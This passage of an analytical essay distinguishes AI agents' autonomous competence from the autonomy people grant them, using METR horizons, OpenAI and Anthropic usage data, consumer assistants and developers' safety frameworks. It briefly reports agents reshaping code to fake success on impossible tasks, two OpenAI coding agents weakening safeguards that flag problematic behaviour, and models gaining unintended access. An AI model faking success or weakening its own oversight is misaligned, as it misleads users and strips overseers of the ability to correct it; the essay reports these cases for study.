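The opposing argument is that autonomy can't be a capability, because a user can change it by changing a setting. People can run the same model at many levels of autonomy, as Feng and colleagues showed with their research agent, so the model does not determine the level.

Autonomy in this sense matters even when ability stays the same. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They varied who chose the goal and the method, and kept the system's other properties the same. When the user ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's causal role at 82 on a 100-point scale and the AI's at 62. When the user asked only for money and the AI chose to hack, they rated the AI's role at 80 and the user's at 51. These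 are opinions about invented cases, but they suggest that people care about a system's freedom from control as well as its ability.

The argument establishes that people choose a level of autonomy below the ceiling set by the system's competence, but not that they choose the ceiling itself. Suppose an agent usually completes four-hour tasks alone and nearly always fails at 40-hour ones. Its user can make it stop for approval every few minutes or let it work alone until it finishes, but letting it work alone on a 40-hour task won't make it succeed. To raise the ceiling, someone has to train the model further, improve the scaffold or pay for more computation. Those are human choices too, but they change what the system can do.

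Conversely, METR's data show that the limit of what AI models can do unaided has risen, but not how close to that limit anyone uses them.

### Hard cases

Competence and permission are easy to tell apart in some cases. A strong model that needs approval for every step has high autonomous competence but little granted autonomy. The approvals do not lower its competence, though they can make it hard to measure, because a person who rejects bad commands is also helping the model. A weak model in an unattended loop has full permission but little competence, and running for hours does not make it more competent if it only repeats the same failing command.

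Comparing one model in two scaffolds is harder, because the answer depends on how the scaffolds differ. If the only difference is that one requires approval, the two systems have the same competence but different permissions. If one makes the model consider six commands before acting, the systems may also differ in competence. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) write that the same model's profile "may vary hugely" with its tools and environment, since these affect how much it can change in the world.

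Some models could finish a task but stop to ask the user a question. In *tdko's Shortform*, the forum user tdko describes giving coding agents a task that rested on a mistake, such as a request to display information that the program doesn't have yet. GPT-5 would work for a long time and alter the code until the result looked like success "if you squint", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would generally stop and ask for clarification. tdko prefers the second behaviour but suspects that it scores worse on METR's tests. This is one person's experience, but when a request can't be carried out as written, only the user knows what should happen instead, so even a very capable agent ought to ask.

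In other cases, the agent asks for help it doesn't need. An evaluator can check this by telling it that nobody will answer. If it then succeeds, it already had the competence, and it has the capability on Harding and Sharadin's definition. If it fails, it needed the help. When the agent simply stops, a pass-or-fail score can't distinguish these two cases.

The last case is a model that needs one sentence of human help. Kwa and colleagues describe a security puzzle in which agents had to open a file with an unknown encoding. Even the best models tried one encoding after another, and none ran the standard command that would have identified it. A person could have suggested the command in a few words. An agent that can't finish without such a hint strictly lacks autonomous competence on that task, and METR would fail it just as it would an agent that made no progress. That score correctly reflects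 whether the agent can work alone, but it is a poor measure of how much human effort the agent saves. Human effort also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of interventions. METR expects that an agent needing half as many will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work.

The meaning of "without help" becomes unclear on very long tasks. In METR's note on the method's limits, Kwa asks what a three-year horizon would mean. The AI might be able to replace a person on a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or it might be able to do the whole job with no feedback. METR's tasks cannot show which, because none involves repeated exchange with a human. The ambiguity arises because the standard is human performance. METR can time people working alone on an eight-hour task, but hardly anyone works alone for three years, so an AI could match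 a person on a project of that length and still need help from others.

### What is a dispute over words, and what is not

Researchers use "autonomy" to mean both competence and permission, sometimes within one paper. Wang and colleagues define autonomy as a capability boundary and then advise users how to choose an agent's autonomy level. They recommend giving an agent simpler pieces of a programming task if it is unlikely to reach the required success rate on the whole task.

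Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one of four dimensions of an agent, along with efficacy (how much the agent can affect its environment), goal complexity and generality. They describe autonomy as a capacity to act "without external direction or control", which sounds like an ability, but their six levels, adapted from those for self-driving vehicles, combine ability with supervision. At the level of "partial autonomy", the system can carry out a range of tasks and a person must be ready to take control. They cite METR's task lengths only as a possible measure of goal complexity, so in their scheme the time horizon measures what an agent can do but not its autonomy.

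In *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers evaluate agents, Lassiter and Bent (2026) observe that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. They contrast this with Feng and colleagues' view that evaluators should also measure how much involvement an agent requests from its user. But like the results of Feng and colleagues' assisted evaluation, these requests depend on both the agent's competence and what it is permitted to do.

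Much of the disagreement is therefore about words. Suppose two people agree that an agent can finish eight-hour tasks alone and that its users approve every command. One calls the agent highly autonomous, and the other says it has hardly any autonomy. No experiment could settle their disagreement, but it disappears once they distinguish autonomous competence from granted autonomy. In these terms, the ability to work unaided is a capability. METR's results are good evidence that this ability has grown in software work, but they are not evidence that people have given AI systems more freedom.

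Other disagreements are about facts that researchers can measure, such as how far a better scaffold or a larger budget extends a given model's horizon, and whether cheap tests without an agent loop predict it. They could also test whether the horizon tracks independence specifically by giving agents the same long tasks twice, once alone and once with a person who answers questions. If the gap between the two scores shrank in newer models, those models would be gaining independence, but if both scores rose together, the growth would be mostly in general ability.

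## How ability and permission relate in systems in use

In 2026 many people gave agents more freedom as the agents became able to finish longer tasks alone, as we might expect. But anyone who delegates work also has to consider how much harm a failure would do and whether they would notice it, and a time horizon measures neither.

### Reliability and the decision to delegate

An agent with a 50% time horizon of four hours is not ready to take over every task that takes a person less than four hours. In METR's note on the method's limits, Kwa writes that some tasks, where reliability is critical and people find it hard to check the result, are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

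A much less reliable agent can still be useful when its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes a person t hours, an agent succeeds with probability p, and writing the request and checking the result take c hours. If a failure only means that the person has to do the task, delegating takes c + (1 − p)t hours of their time on average, which is less than t whenever c is less than pt. With an even chance of success on a four-hour task, delegating saves time as long as prompting and checking take under two hours. If they take three hours, the agent has to succeed more than 75% of the time. This calculation leaves out unnoticed failures, which are the main reason some work needs 98% reliability.

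It also shows why, as Kwa warns, doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. A longer horizon raises p but may barely change c. Kwa writes that converting horizons into a gain in research speed would require recording how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code themselves when an agent assists them.

### Success on real work

OpenAI has published figures from its own laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 18 November, covers how the company's researchers use coding agents. OpenAI estimated how long the delegated tasks would take a person, and how often agents completed them without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results:

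| Estimated human time | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so better models are not the only possible explanation for the rise. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% at writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

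METR's formula can roughly convert these percentages into time horizons. If the typical task takes three hours in the shorter band and six in the longer one, the 50% horizon would have risen from about 54 minutes in March to 2 hours 20 minutes in October, doubling roughly every five months. The 80% horizon would have risen only from 13 minutes to 17, because success improved proportionally more on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve of success rate against task length. These figures are illustrative and are not OpenAI's own. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they lie far below the task lengths in the table.

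Google's account of its own research is more cautious. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", but also finds that AI is automating some components of the research while humans remain involved.

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data discredit the popular forecasts. He compares the companies' internal horizons with METR-style estimates for the same models. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

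The larger numbers in this comparison are extrapolations from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks into one score. METR did not measure them, so some of the gap may be an error in the conversion. But a gap would probably remain with measured values. If the best models now have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours, as Faisal's report on METR's November update suggests, that is about 17 times the 2 hours 20 minutes in the illustration above.

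Much of the remaining difference could arise because METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR times people who are new to a project, and in Kwa and colleagues' small test such people took 5 to 18 times longer than the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, who know the code, a two-hour task at OpenAI might count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Naam attributes the difference to benchmarks favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can score, while real work is messier. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, a manager who reads METR's hours as hours of an experienced employee's work will delegate too much.

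Naam responds to the objections that ECI may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies in the comparison, and that some real tasks may be impossible. The last objection is a serious problem for any 80% horizon, because if more than one request in five is impossible as written, even a perfect agent would appear to have a horizon of zero. Kwa similarly points out that a benchmark with 2% broken tasks would put every model's 99% horizon at zero. Naam's ratios are therefore good evidence that benchmark hours don't transfer directly to hours of office work, but weaker evidence about how able the models are.

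Paid freelance work offers a test outside the AI companies. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. So the rapid growth in competence extends to work that clients paid for. Yet Astra, which can reportedly finish a working week's worth of software work, fell short on nearly four in five projects.

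### How much autonomy people grant

Researchers at OpenAI delegate heavily despite these failure rates. Their agents ran for a combined average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). More than two thirds of the researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents at once, and someone running four agents can hardly approve every step. However, the researchers mostly delegate execution and direct the work themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August.

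Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "led", meaning that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The company estimates, partly from Claude's own ratings, that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. In one example that The Rundown AI describes, Claude was able to diagnose a broken data pipeline, repair it and test the repair, but it asked an engineer to decide whether to deploy the fix.

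The fullest evidence on users outside the laboratories comes from Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code and of the interface through which other companies use its models. In Claude Code, the median turn (one unbroken run of work) stayed at about 45 seconds. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

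Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that newcomers approve each action in advance and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. Whether experienced users grant more autonomy therefore depends on whether it is measured by approvals or interruptions.

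Users sometimes interrupt an agent that does not need help. They most often interrupted Claude to supply missing context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 19% of cases, the users already had enough help, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. A measure of unaided completion in real use, such as OpenAI's, may therefore count a task as a failure even though the agent could have finished it.

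Anthropic infers that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Its main argument is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly, without a jump at each new model, which suggests that users were gradually extending freedom to models that could already have used it. This is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that the product also improved and that users may have set harder tasks. Anthropic also compares METR's horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, nearly five hours of human work, with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but this adds little because, as Anthropic warns, the two are not directly comparable. A better test would give similar users the same tasks with approvals on and off, and check whether the results were worse with approvals off.

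Competence and permission rose together among Anthropic's own staff. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But permission doesn't always follow competence. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter, although the models had not become less capable. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users grew rapidly and people returned from holiday projects to narrower work tasks.

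More competent agents may also gain freedom because close supervision becomes impractical. When other companies used Claude, people were involved in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic suggests that one reason is the difficulty of approving each step of a long task. If so, a person who hands over such a task has largely accepted a higher level of autonomy, whether or not they thought of it as a separate decision. Still, about 80% of actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications itself and tended to overestimate human involvement.

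Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". The model contributes by stopping to ask questions, which Claude did more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. How much of its permitted freedom an agent uses therefore depends partly on how its developer trained it to handle uncertainty.

### Personal assistants and the "not yet unlocked" level

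Morris and colleagues' example of Level 5, the autonomous personal assistant, is now a consumer product. OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, can browse the web on their own initiative, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. They launched in September 2026, and in December OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Meta's competing agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

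The label "not yet unlocked" may still be accurate, because unlocking requires successful deployment at full autonomy, and ten million sign-ups show only that people are willing to try the product. An assistant that acts on its own initiative has gone beyond Level 2, where the AI acts only when a person invokes it. If it still seeks guidance on important steps, it fits Level 4 better than Level 5. To show that Level 5 has been unlocked, OpenAI or Meta would need evidence that their assistants act reliably and as users intend without continuous oversight.

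Granted autonomy also involves more than one setting, including which accounts the assistant can use and how often it must ask for approval. One user might connect only a calendar, while another connects an email account and a payment card. The model is the same in both cases, but the assistant can do far more damage in the second, even if it asks for approval equally often.

Models can also gain access by accident. In 2026, mistakes in the set-up of some tests gave models wider access to outside systems than their developers intended.

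### Autonomy in developers' safety frameworks

AI developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous capabilities they test for and how they will respond. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, a trial version from December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks, alongside cybersecurity, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Version 2, which OpenAI first applied to its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, tracks biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It keeps "long-range autonomy" only as a subject for further research.

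Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* doesn't treat autonomy as a separate category either. Version 3.1 sets capability levels for machine learning research and for stealth and situational awareness, a model's abilities to evade oversight and to understand its own circumstances. Both companies organise their tests around what a model might do with autonomy, such as improving other AI systems, rather than around autonomy itself.

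Anthropic has used "autonomy" in both senses. The "Autonomy evaluations" in a 2025 safety report from the company test what a model can do on its own, with tasks that include difficult software repairs, training a language model and writing a compiler. The company's 2026 usage study instead describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment rather than a fixed property of a model.

Whether autonomy is a capability or a permission affects which precautions make sense. If it is a capability, developers should test for it before release and give the agent full permission during the test, so that they don't partly measure their own restrictions. The result remains relevant if a user later turns off approval requirements. If autonomy is a permission, the natural precautions are limited accounts, approval for consequential actions and monitoring, which a company can tighten after release or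 apply only to some customers.

Tests before release can miss problems that appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use, OpenAI saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught. It paused access, which took away the model's permission to act but left its abilities unchanged. OpenAI then built new evaluations, worked on the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole runs and gave users more control.

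Limits on permission can also fail, sometimes because of what an agent can do. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI said in an October incident report that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. An agent that can alter its own supervision may end up with more freedom than anyone chose to give it, so a developer needs to know how capable the agent is before relying on those limits. This is a good reason to combine capability assessments with limits on permission, as Google DeepMind does by pairing its capability levels with security measures and restrictions on deployment.

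Anthropic advises policymakers against requiring human approval for every action an agent takes, because experienced users tend to supervise by watching and interrupting, and constant prompts could slow them down without making anyone safer. It recommends asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene effectively. That is harder to verify than an approval setting, especially in fields such as law and medicine, where checking an agent's work can take a lot of effort.
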